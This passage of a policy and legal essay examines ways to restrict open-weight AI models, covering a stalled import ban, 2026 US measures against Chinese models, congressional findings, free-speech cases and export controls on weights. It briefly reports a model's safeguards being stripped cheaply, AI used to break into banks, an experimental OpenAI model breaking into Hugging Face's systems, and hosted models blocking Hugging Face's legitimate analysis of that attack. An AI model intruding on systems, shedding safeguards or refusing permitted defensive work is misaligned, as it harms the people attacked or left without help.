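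The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and stayed there. As of July 2026, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) showed no amendments, and the American Institute of Physics' page on the bill showed no cosponsors and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Stopping a model at the source or at the border

The Gladstone plan would stop developers from publishing their models. This is practical because there are few frontier developers, and a regulator would already know who they are and could inspect their records of training computation. Publishing is also easy to prove because it happens in public. But an American regulator has no power over DeepSeek, a Hangzhou-based company whose V3 model falls well within Tier 3.

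Hawley's import ban would cover DeepSeek's models, along with thousands of small Chinese models that nobody considers dangerous. It would not cover French models or a frontier model that an American company released at home. A member state of an exclusive development agreement could combine the two approaches by adopting Gladstone's rules for its own developers and banning imports of listed models from any non-member state.

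The import ban would still be hard to enforce against individuals. If the police found R1 on Rui's drive, a provenance test could show that DeepSeek had made the model, but nothing in the weights would show whether he got them from China in August or from his sister. The prosecutor would need download logs or a confession. Legislatures that ban the import of drugs usually ban possession as well, so that a prosecutor does not have to prove how the drugs arrived. Hawley's bill does not ban possession, so Rui would probably avoid prison and keep his copy.

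## The 2026 dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models in the United States

After Hawley's bill stalled, American companies kept building products on Chinese models, and by the summer of 2026 officials were again discussing how to stop them. No exclusive development agreement exists, so these models' weights aren't unauthorized, but the American government is in much the same position as a member state would be if a country outside such an agreement published a strong model. The developers are abroad, so a ban would fall mostly on the Americans who download their work. By late November 2026 the government had barred one Chinese company's technology from federal civilian agencies but had not made it illegal for anyone else to download, hold or run a Chinese model.

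### July 2026

The administration complained mainly about distillation. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale" (*Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, Reuters via NDTV). The same month, two House committees began investigating the risks of American companies' growing use of Chinese models (*Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

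On 8 July, Engadget relayed a CNBC report that the government wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI, which companies were adopting to cut costs (Cooper, 2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month and claimed that it performed at the frontier level in some areas. If that is right, anyone with enough chips could now run a rival to American companies' commercial models without paying a developer.

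Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), other officials suggested that they were about to retaliate with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Officials do not appear to have published a draft, so companies could not tell whether the restrictions would cover models they had already downloaded.

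Industry replied with two letters, which JP Schnapper-Casteras quotes in an article for the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies, signed the letter of 22 July with 178 other founders and companies. They argued that cutting startups off from models available abroad would "function as a tax on intelligence" while foreign competitors kept access. They also cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models, from any country, to power their products. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies wrote that open-weight models strengthen competition and may be important for safety.

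The signatories had a financial interest in the outcome, since startups save money by using cheap models and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them. Their campaign seems to have had some early success. MacCarthy reports that the administration's new voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, and he attributes this partly to the industry campaign. If so, officials who had been threatening open models in July were treating them more leniently than closed ones by mid-August.

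### Restrictions by late November

In October, the Department of Homeland Security imposed the main restriction, banning DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two wider restrictions of the same kind that Congress was considering. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defense bill would require the Defense Department to prohibit the purchase, deployment or use of models associated with ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Neither had become law by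 mid-October.

The ban in section 1651 extends to derivative models, defined as those whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. This covers fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation. The provenance tests often miss distillation, but that is less of a problem in procurement than it would be in a criminal court. The Defense Department can ask a vendor to certify where its model came from and refuse to buy if the answer is unsatisfactory, whereas a prosecutor can't make the accused prove that a model wasn't derived from a restricted one.

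A broader rule was already in draft in the spring for contractors to the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, the proposed contract clause would forbid them to use any foreign AI in their work, including open-source components. That would exclude French models as well as Chinese ones.

In November, officials were discussing a much milder rule for private companies, which would make firms such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. NDTV's sources described it as a way to discourage the use of Chinese AI without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

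| Measure | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies | Issued by October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies, and indirectly their software suppliers | Introduced 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defense bill | Defense Department | Not law by mid-October |
| General Services Administration clause | Its contractors, in contract work | Draft in the spring |
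| Disclosure rule | Companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

None of these would make Inês, who keeps DeepSeek's R1 on a drive in Boston, delete it.

### What the House committees found

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China published their findings on 20 November. Their chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove the equipment. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because people can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products.

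The main evidence on how widely Americans use the models comes from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. The share of downloads can differ from the share of users, because one company's automated system may download the same model hundreds of times while another company downloads it once and copies it to a thousand servers.

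The committees also used data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American requests there, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, since companies that run a model on their own machines don't appear in OpenRouter's records. The figure could also overstate their use, because people who sign up for a service that lets them switch models are probably more interested in cheap ones than the average company is.

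The case studies are more concrete:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Its assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has authorized 25 families of Chinese models and deployed them in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
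- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

Airbnb and DoorDash have never paid a Chinese developer, so nobody could detect their use of these models from invoices. Anysphere's customers could have used a model derived from a Chinese one without knowing it or holding any weights. A ban on possession would make Anysphere liable but not its customers, though a badly drafted ban on "use" might cover them too.

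Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a congressional advisory commission, counted over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone on Hugging Face. If Zhang and colleagues' test identified these derivatives at the same rate as it identified related pairs, it would miss about 12,000 of them.

The committees are less convincing about the harm this use causes. They cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also warn that ordinary security tests might miss problems. Uren calls this warning "a bit handwavy" because it applies to any AI system. He is reassured that DoorDash treats the models' output as untrusted and checks its model files against published hashes. Yeni Şafak points out that the committees did not show that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive information through a Chinese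 model.

The committees' evidence about attackers is more worrying. According to them, an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits without human help. They also cite an estimate that removing its safeguards cost $4,400 and reduced its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. In a South Korean case they cite, an attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model to break into several banks and other financial institutions in the autumn. These are reasons to worry about the models being available anywhere, but a ban on American use would not stop attackers in other countries from using them.

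### What the committees would forbid

The committees make twelve recommendations. The restrictions among them would:

- ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, with a narrow waiver process
- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water
- stop organizations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them.

None of the recommendations described in the published accounts would forbid private individuals or ordinary companies from downloading, holding or running a Chinese model. Airbnb could keep its assistant unless it offered the assistant to the government. If Inês won a contract to translate manuals for the Navy, she would have to use another model for that job, but she could keep R1 on the same computer and use it to translate a dishwasher manual. If she used R1 for the Navy anyway, she would probably lose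 the contract, and she would be in more serious trouble if she lied about it.

Other recommendations would help the government find out which models people use. The committees want a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and components in a product. These measures might have let Anysphere's customers know about Kimi from the start. If the government later banned a model, it would also have a list of companies to contact, though the list would leave out companies that had lied about using the model.

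The committees' main alternative to restriction is an American open-weight program with public computing power, federal customers, and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks this is their best idea, because companies will otherwise keep choosing Chinese models. American models accessed over the internet can cost up to 30 times as much per token, and the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that has a similar aim and would also publicize the risks of Chinese models.

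A country that joined an exclusive development agreement could not copy this program, because its companies would no longer be allowed to train frontier models. It could offer a legal substitute only if the exclusive developer released one. Otherwise, companies would have a strong reason to keep using the prohibited models.

### Punishing distillation

The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, drafted by Representative Bill Huizenga, would direct the government to identify organizations in China and Russia that improperly extract results from American models to build their own. The government would then consider putting them on the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, or imposing sanctions under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are possible targets.

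The House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to consider the bill in April 2026. The bill does not appear to have become law. According to NDTV, as of 18 November officials had not punished any Chinese AI company over distillation.

The bill does not target people who use the resulting models. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, such as chips or software, but does not cover files the company gives away. Zhipu, for example, is already on the list, and its newest weights are still publicly available.

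Sanctions under the 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, could have more effect on users. They can bar Americans from any dealings with a sanctioned company, and anyone who wilfully breaks them faces up to 20 years in prison. It is unclear whether downloading a model for free from Moonshot would count as dealing with the company, or whether Inês would be doing so by still relying on a licence it granted her years earlier. The law stops the president from using these powers to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exception to block an order removing TikTok from app stores. A downloader could argue that published weights are information too, but no court appears to have decided this.

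The bill would therefore be unlikely to lead to a downloader's conviction. It would also be poorly suited to dealing with dangerous models, because whether a developer paid for its training data or used stolen answers does not determine how dangerous the model is. For a government worried about what people could do with the weights, distillation matters mainly because it helps foreign developers catch up faster.

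American companies can make distillation harder without a new law. Anthropic said in October that its new defenses had cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. David Sacks, a prominent adviser on AI to President Trump, suggested that such defenses could reduce the need for the government to intervene, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. The defenses can't remove what developers have already put into published weights.

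### The case for a ban that leaks

The usual objection to banning open-weight models is that it wouldn't work. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control say the same about guns, yet many governments have banned them, and he thinks the public is much safer as a result. Governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child abuse images, knowing that some people will break the law. Prohibited models, like stolen credit cards, would still be available but would be unattractive to ordinary companies.

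He is right that a law can be useful without being airtight, but how useful it is depends on who is likely to cause the harm. Suppose that 10,000 American organizations would use a dangerous model, and that 95% of them would give it up if it were banned. If they were all equally likely to have a serious accident with it, the ban would cut the expected number of accidents by 95%. If the danger comes from five hostile groups that would find a copy anyway, the ban would barely reduce it. Gun bans probably prevent many deaths because ordinary people kill themselves and each other with guns that happen to be at hand. Some harm from AI models might be similar, such as a careless company releasing an unreliable agent onto the internet, but an engineered pandemic would not be.

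The comparison with guns also fails because seizing a gun leaves one fewer gun, whereas anyone with another copy of a model's weights can replace those on a seized drive the same day.

MacCarthy answers part of this by arguing that bad actors would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company to run them, and that American law can reach both. This is roughly true of the largest models, because few people own the seven H100s needed to run them. It is less true of small models, which run on a gaming computer, and weights can spread without a platform, as LLaMA's did by torrent. He concedes that the law can't easily reach offshore facilities and recommends cooperation with China to deal with them, so even by his account the ban needs an international agreement to work well.

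The law he wants is also much narrower than the one officials were discussing. He calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" and would outlaw only those that fail a safety assessment. Such a law would be hard to apply to a foreign developer that never submits its model. If the law allowed unassessed models, a developer with a dangerous one would be better off not submitting it. If it prohibited them, every foreign model would be illegal until tested, which in practice is close to the general ban he opposes. The government could avoid this problem by testing published models itself. CNAS (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. That would be fast enough to warn companies but not to prevent the first copies from being made.

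The committees' argument about dependence is weaker than their comparison with Huawei suggests. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if relations with China break down. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one that is embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. DoorDash has an interest in playing down its dependence, but Anysphere does not seem locked in either. It is exploring a move away from Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

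### Conduct and code

Schnapper-Casteras opposes a ban because he thinks regulators should focus on "conduct, not code". The government can already prosecute fraud and trade secret theft, restrict access to advanced chips, and decline to buy products it distrusts. It can do all of this without stopping private companies from running weights that anyone can download. He points out that US officials were also alarmed by strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, but banned neither outright. He is not a neutral observer, since he is a partner and general counsel at a firm that invests in AI companies, but his argument doesn't depend on his position.

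The slogan is of limited help, because downloading a file, hosting it and running it are all conduct. The disagreement is about when the law should apply. A law that applies only after fraud or an attack leaves nearly all users alone, but it may come too late. This approach works well for distillation, where the wrong consists of opening fraudulent accounts and evading access controls, but badly for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because punishing the plotters afterward does not undo the attack.

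Schnapper-Casteras also asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, and to a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. Drafters could settle these questions by forbidding anyone to run the model in the United States, defining derivatives as section 1651 does, and applying the law to Americans who use a foreign host. But each choice has drawbacks. Exempting derivatives would let anyone escape the ban by quantizing the file, while covering them would extend the ban to tens of thousands of models whose makers may not know what they started from, and to products like Composer 2 whose makers don't advertise their origins.

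A ban would also take useful tools away from cybersecurity defenders. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with AI models hosted by other companies, but those models blocked the work. It used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead. The China FIREWALL Act has an exception for security research by federal agencies. A broader exception could cover cases like Hugging Face's, but it would have to apply automatically, because a company under attack can't wait three weeks for a licence.

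On the evidence available in November, the case against a general ban on Chinese models is stronger than the case for one. Most of the uses the committees found are routine, such as customer support, and nobody has shown that they harm anyone. This reasoning would not apply to banning a particular model that independent testers had found dangerous.

### How far behind, and for how long

The case for restricting foreign weights gets stronger as they approach the frontier. Finke describes a seven-month American lead, which matches an estimate that the research group Epoch AI published in January 2026 and that Mahmood (2026) cites in testimony to Congress. Epoch's figure is an average since 2023. It compares countries, but it is a reasonable proxy for the gap between open and closed models because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best American models are mostly closed.

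The gap may be shorter for some abilities. The committees report that Zhipu's model matched Mythos Preview at building cyber exploits about five months after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. This is a single comparison of one skill, and the American developer that reported it competes with Zhipu. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

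The order banning DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies became public in October 2026, 21 months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. That is three times the average gap. If a possession offense required a new decision for each model, and each decision took that long, people would have a far stronger model by the time the old one became illegal.

China may restrict access to its models before the United States bans them. According to the committees, China has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If China stopped publishing its best weights, American companies would lose access to new ones even without an American ban. The weights they already had would still work but would become more outdated each month.

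This kind of restraint by a non-member would help an exclusive development agreement. Member states would have fewer new foreign models to worry about, and a ban on possessing weights would mostly affect people with old ones. But Beijing would be acting for its own reasons and could change its policy, and a single leak could start newer weights circulating again.

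## Export controls on encryption software and on model weights

An export control limits what people may send abroad or hand to foreigners. China would be using one if it stopped foreigners from getting its best models. The United States applied export controls to encryption software in the 1990s, while the software was spreading on the internet, and wrote a similar rule for model weights in January 2025. Neither made it a crime for an American to keep the software or weights at home.

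### PGP and the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Until the end of 1996, most encryption software was on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. Anyone who wilfully exported it without a licence from the State Department risked ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Officials readily approved mass-market software for export only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Within the United States, people could use any encryption they liked.

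In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys of at least 128 bits. He gave it to friends, it was posted on American online services, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years. Their case depended on whether someone who posts a program on an American server has exported it when a foreigner downloads it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason, so no court ruled on the question.

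The State Department did not treat books as munitions. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write, as a book. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of a later version on more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and corrected the text until they had a working program that nobody had exported illegally. This method wouldn't work for a large model. Printing a trillion 4-bit weights at one character each, with 5,000 characters to a page, would take 200 million pages, or 400,000 500-page books.

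President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules at the end of 1996. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. Two years later the government dropped that condition. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a technical review. People could also post source code freely online if they told the government where it was.

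### What the encryption controls stopped

The controls worked fairly well on large companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everybody else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key would have taken the same machines 2^88 times as long. Many Americans also ended up with the weaker version, because the strong one was more trouble to get.

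People who wanted strong encryption and knew where to look could still get it. PGP was free abroad, and a George Washington University survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. But the controls probably delayed strong encryption as the default by several years. Because most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, that delay may have been valuable to American intelligence agencies. The controls also made browsing less secure later, because many servers kept supporting the weak export versions long after anyone needed them. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using those versions.

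The limit on encryption key length was easier to check than a limit on training computation would be, because an official could usually find the key length in a product's manual.

France went further than the United States and required a permit to use strong encryption, until it relaxed the rule in 1999. In 1997 a committee of the US House approved a bill that would have banned the domestic sale and import of encryption products that did not give police a way to read the encrypted data. The bill never became law, and US controls on encryption remained export controls.

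### When code counts as speech

Several people challenged the encryption controls under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. In these cases a court first decides whether the First Amendment covers the code and, if it does, whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict it. The government can more easily justify restricting what the code does on a computer than restricting the ideas in it.

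| Case | Files | Did the court treat the code as speech? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn v. Department of State* (trial court, 1996) | Source code from a textbook, on a floppy disk | The judge assumed so | Karn lost; an appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed |
| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Source code of an encryption program | Yes | Bernstein won, but the court withdrew the opinion |
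| *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Encryption programs for a law course | Yes | Back to the trial court, under the new rules |
| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | A program that unlocks DVDs | Yes | Corley lost and could not post the program |

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it. Officials said yes, but they said no when he asked about a disk containing the same code. A judge upheld the distinction because the government was worried about how easily someone abroad could run the code on the disk, not about the ideas it expressed.

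Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, but the State Department refused to let him publish the program or the paper describing it. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts how the trial judge compared source code to mathematical and musical notation, and suggested that even object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, was protected language. The Ninth Circuit agreed about source code, because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to each other, but expressly declined to rule on object code. It also held that source code doesn't lose its protection just because it can be turned into a working program. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and never issued a new one. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding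 precedent, though other judges have often cited it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got an answer much like Karn's from the Commerce Department, which told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that source code is an "expressive means" of exchanging ideas about programming, and that what the code does matters only when a court weighs the government's interest in regulating it. Orin Kerr, another law professor, objected that this reasoning would cover too many things. As Rozenshtein quotes him, the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it over and let the other person take it apart, but that doesn't make a padlock speech.

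Eric Corley published a hacker magazine and posted the same DVD program that Andrew Bunner had. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law at issue targeted the program's ability to unlock discs. The trial judge had rejected the argument that an order was pointless because copies were all over the internet, since accepting it would reward people for helping to spread them. Bunner won on similar facts because trade-secret claims depend on secrecy. If a legislature banned a model for what it can do, *Corley* suggests that wide distribution would be no defense.

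### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that weights are more like object code than source code. People who know some Python can read a short program and see what it does, but even an expert can't do that with a list of billions of numbers. People share weights mainly so that computers can run inference with them. He considers the argument that weights are a kind of scientific data, which may deserve protection even if nobody can read it, but replies that their main use is still to make a machine do something.

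Rozenshtein also makes two concessions. The First Amendment applies if someone posts a model to protest AI regulation, though the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest. The bigger concession concerns people who want to use the model. A government can't ban the sale of a video game just because its object code is unreadable, and Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on sharing weights might similarly violate users' rights. He answers that most users reach models through the cloud and don't need the weights.

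That answer would be much weaker under an exclusive development agreement. If the law also barred companies from running unauthorized models for customers, nobody could use those models through the cloud. The exclusive developer might offer a good substitute, but a court would probably be uneasy about an internationally run body being the only lawful source of the most capable language models.

The best contrary argument starts from the fact that these models mostly produce language. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgement when they decide which posts to show. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, would apply the most demanding constitutional test to laws aimed at such models. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, compares a social media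 company's choices with an AI developer's choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. He adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. On this view, it doesn't matter that people can't read weights, just as it doesn't matter that they can't read the grooves of a record, and a government that bans a model because it explains how to grow a pathogen is objecting to the content of its output.

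This argument is strong against a law aimed at opinions, such as a ban on Chinese models for repeating Beijing's view of Taiwan. It is weaker against a computation threshold that applies regardless of what a model writes, or a ban on models that can break into computers on their own, since breaking in is an act. It also helps the developer, who made the choices, more than someone else who re-uploads the file.

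Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that models have no intentions, so their outputs aren't speech and users have no speech right to receive them. Salib also thinks the outputs are not protected speech, but he compares regulating them to regulating loudspeakers or listening, which get some protection because people need them to communicate.

Salib's approach seems the most likely to appeal to a judge, since it leads to roughly the test the Second Circuit used in *Corley*. A ban on one model that independent testers had found dangerous might well pass that test. It would be harder to defend a ban on every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, because that would cover many harmless files, including Inês's translation model.

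Research papers are much more clearly speech than weights are, and Rozenshtein excludes them and source code from his argument. The MIRI draft's ban on publishing research would therefore probably be harder to defend in American courts than a ban on weights. Mark and Scher have since examined licences for models and secrecy rules for AI research in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), and they accept that the Constitution significantly limits what the government can do.

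### The 2026 ruling

No court appears to have ruled on whether the First Amendment protects model weights. The closest recent decision is the Third Circuit's February 2026 ruling in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, which concerns files for 3D-printed guns. Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs hadn't said enough about their files for the judges to tell whether the First Amendment covered them.

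Defense Distributed lost and asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit rejected *Junger* by considering function at the first stage instead of the second. Under *Junger*, someone who shares model weights has a decent chance of reaching the second stage, where the government must justify the law. Under the Third Circuit's test, they would first have to show that somebody uses the weights, or intends to use them, to express something. A researcher who publishes a small model so that others can study its internal workings might be able to show this, but most people who upload a quantized Qwen would not.

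In September the Supreme Court ordered New Jersey to respond to the petition (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The Court does not appear to have announced whether it will take the case. Some people want a test case about AI itself. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, asking which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression.

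### Keeping a file and publishing one

If courts treated weights as speech, keeping a model at home might have more protection than publishing it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home, although it could punish people for selling them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which people had to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Inês's lawyer would cite both cases if a prosecutor charged her with keeping DeepSeek's R1 on a drive in Boston.

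*Stanley*'s protection has limits. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to punish private possession of child abuse images, partly because the aim was to destroy a market that harms children rather than to control what people think. A government could argue that it too wants only to reduce the number of copies in circulation, not to control what Inês thinks. But her free download pays nobody to train another model, so the market argument is weaker in her case.

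If courts treat weights as a tool, someone who publishes a model has a stronger First Amendment claim than someone who only possesses it. The publisher can at least argue that they are sharing knowledge or making a protest, whereas keeping a private copy expresses nothing. The possessor could still argue that the law is too vague or gives no fair notice, but the First Amendment would be of little use to them.

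Running the model is different because it produces text the user wants to read. Nobody can run a model at home without the file, so a court might treat a ban on possession as a ban on use and apply Rozenshtein's point about video games. No court has tested these arguments on weights. If American judges follow the Third Circuit, a possession offense would face fewer constitutional problems than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

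### Classification 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published the first American export classification for model weights five days before the Biden administration left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule mostly about chips, created classification 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights required a licence for most destinations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. A companion rule extended the control to some weights that foreign companies trained on advanced chips.

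Published weights were exempt, however much computation was used to train them, because American export rules don't generally apply to published technology. BIS also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one. Rivals have little reason to steal such a model if they can download a better one for free.

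The rule also dealt with closed models built on open ones. According to National Law Review, these were exempt unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the computation used for the most advanced open model. Inês's fine-tuning would use about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, roughly 200,000 times less than the threshold.

The limits therefore moved with the best published model. The first row of the table uses Meta's largest Llama 3.1, whose weights were already public when the rule came out. The other two rows are hypothetical.

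| Computation used for the most advanced published model | Closed models needed a licence from | Closed models built on open ones needed a licence after additional training of |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

Companies would have had to work out for themselves whether their models were exempt, which would have required knowing how much computation a competitor had used. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggests that companies that found this difficult could ask BIS to determine whether their models were exempt.

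Exporters never had to comply with the rule. They had 120 days to do so, until 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed 4E091 and its companion rule for foreign models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

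### The law after November 2026

American export law now has no classification specifically for weights. Published weights remain outside the rules. A company can send unpublished weights to most countries without a licence, but it may need one for sanctioned countries, blacklisted companies such as Zhipu, or certain military uses.

The new rule concerns renting chips rather than copying models. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service, not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if they are going to a data center that gives Chinese companies remote access to more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. That threshold is nearly fifty times the private limit in the MIRI draft, so the rule covers large operations, not running a downloaded model.

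BIS can also control a single product by writing to the company that makes it. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government was apparently worried that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company switched off both models for everyone.

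Unlike 4E091, the order didn't rest on a published threshold. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) relays the criticism that it had no formal testing process either. The department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, and access returned from 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026). One customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued and then dropped its case, so no judge decided whether the order was lawful.

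Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable probably wasn't an export. Under the regulations, giving "technology" or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to their home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights, so Anthropic hasn't released the technology to them. Handing over the weights probably would be a release.

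The deemed export rule may not cover model weights, because the regulations exclude object code from it. If weights are like object code, as Rozenshtein argues for free-speech purposes, a company could give them to a foreign employee in California without a licence. The Biden administration avoided this problem by classifying weights as technology (product group E) rather than software. Rozenshtein has also called weights "the actual technology item" in the context of export law. His two positions are compatible because free-speech law and export law apply different tests, but a defense lawyer could still point out the contrast.

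### Foreign weights that are already public

Export controls are poorly suited to an agreement whose members are worried about models published elsewhere, because these controls restrict what leaves a country rather than what enters it. Hawley's bill needed a separate import ban for that reason. Export controls also normally stop applying to files, including model weights, once they are published.

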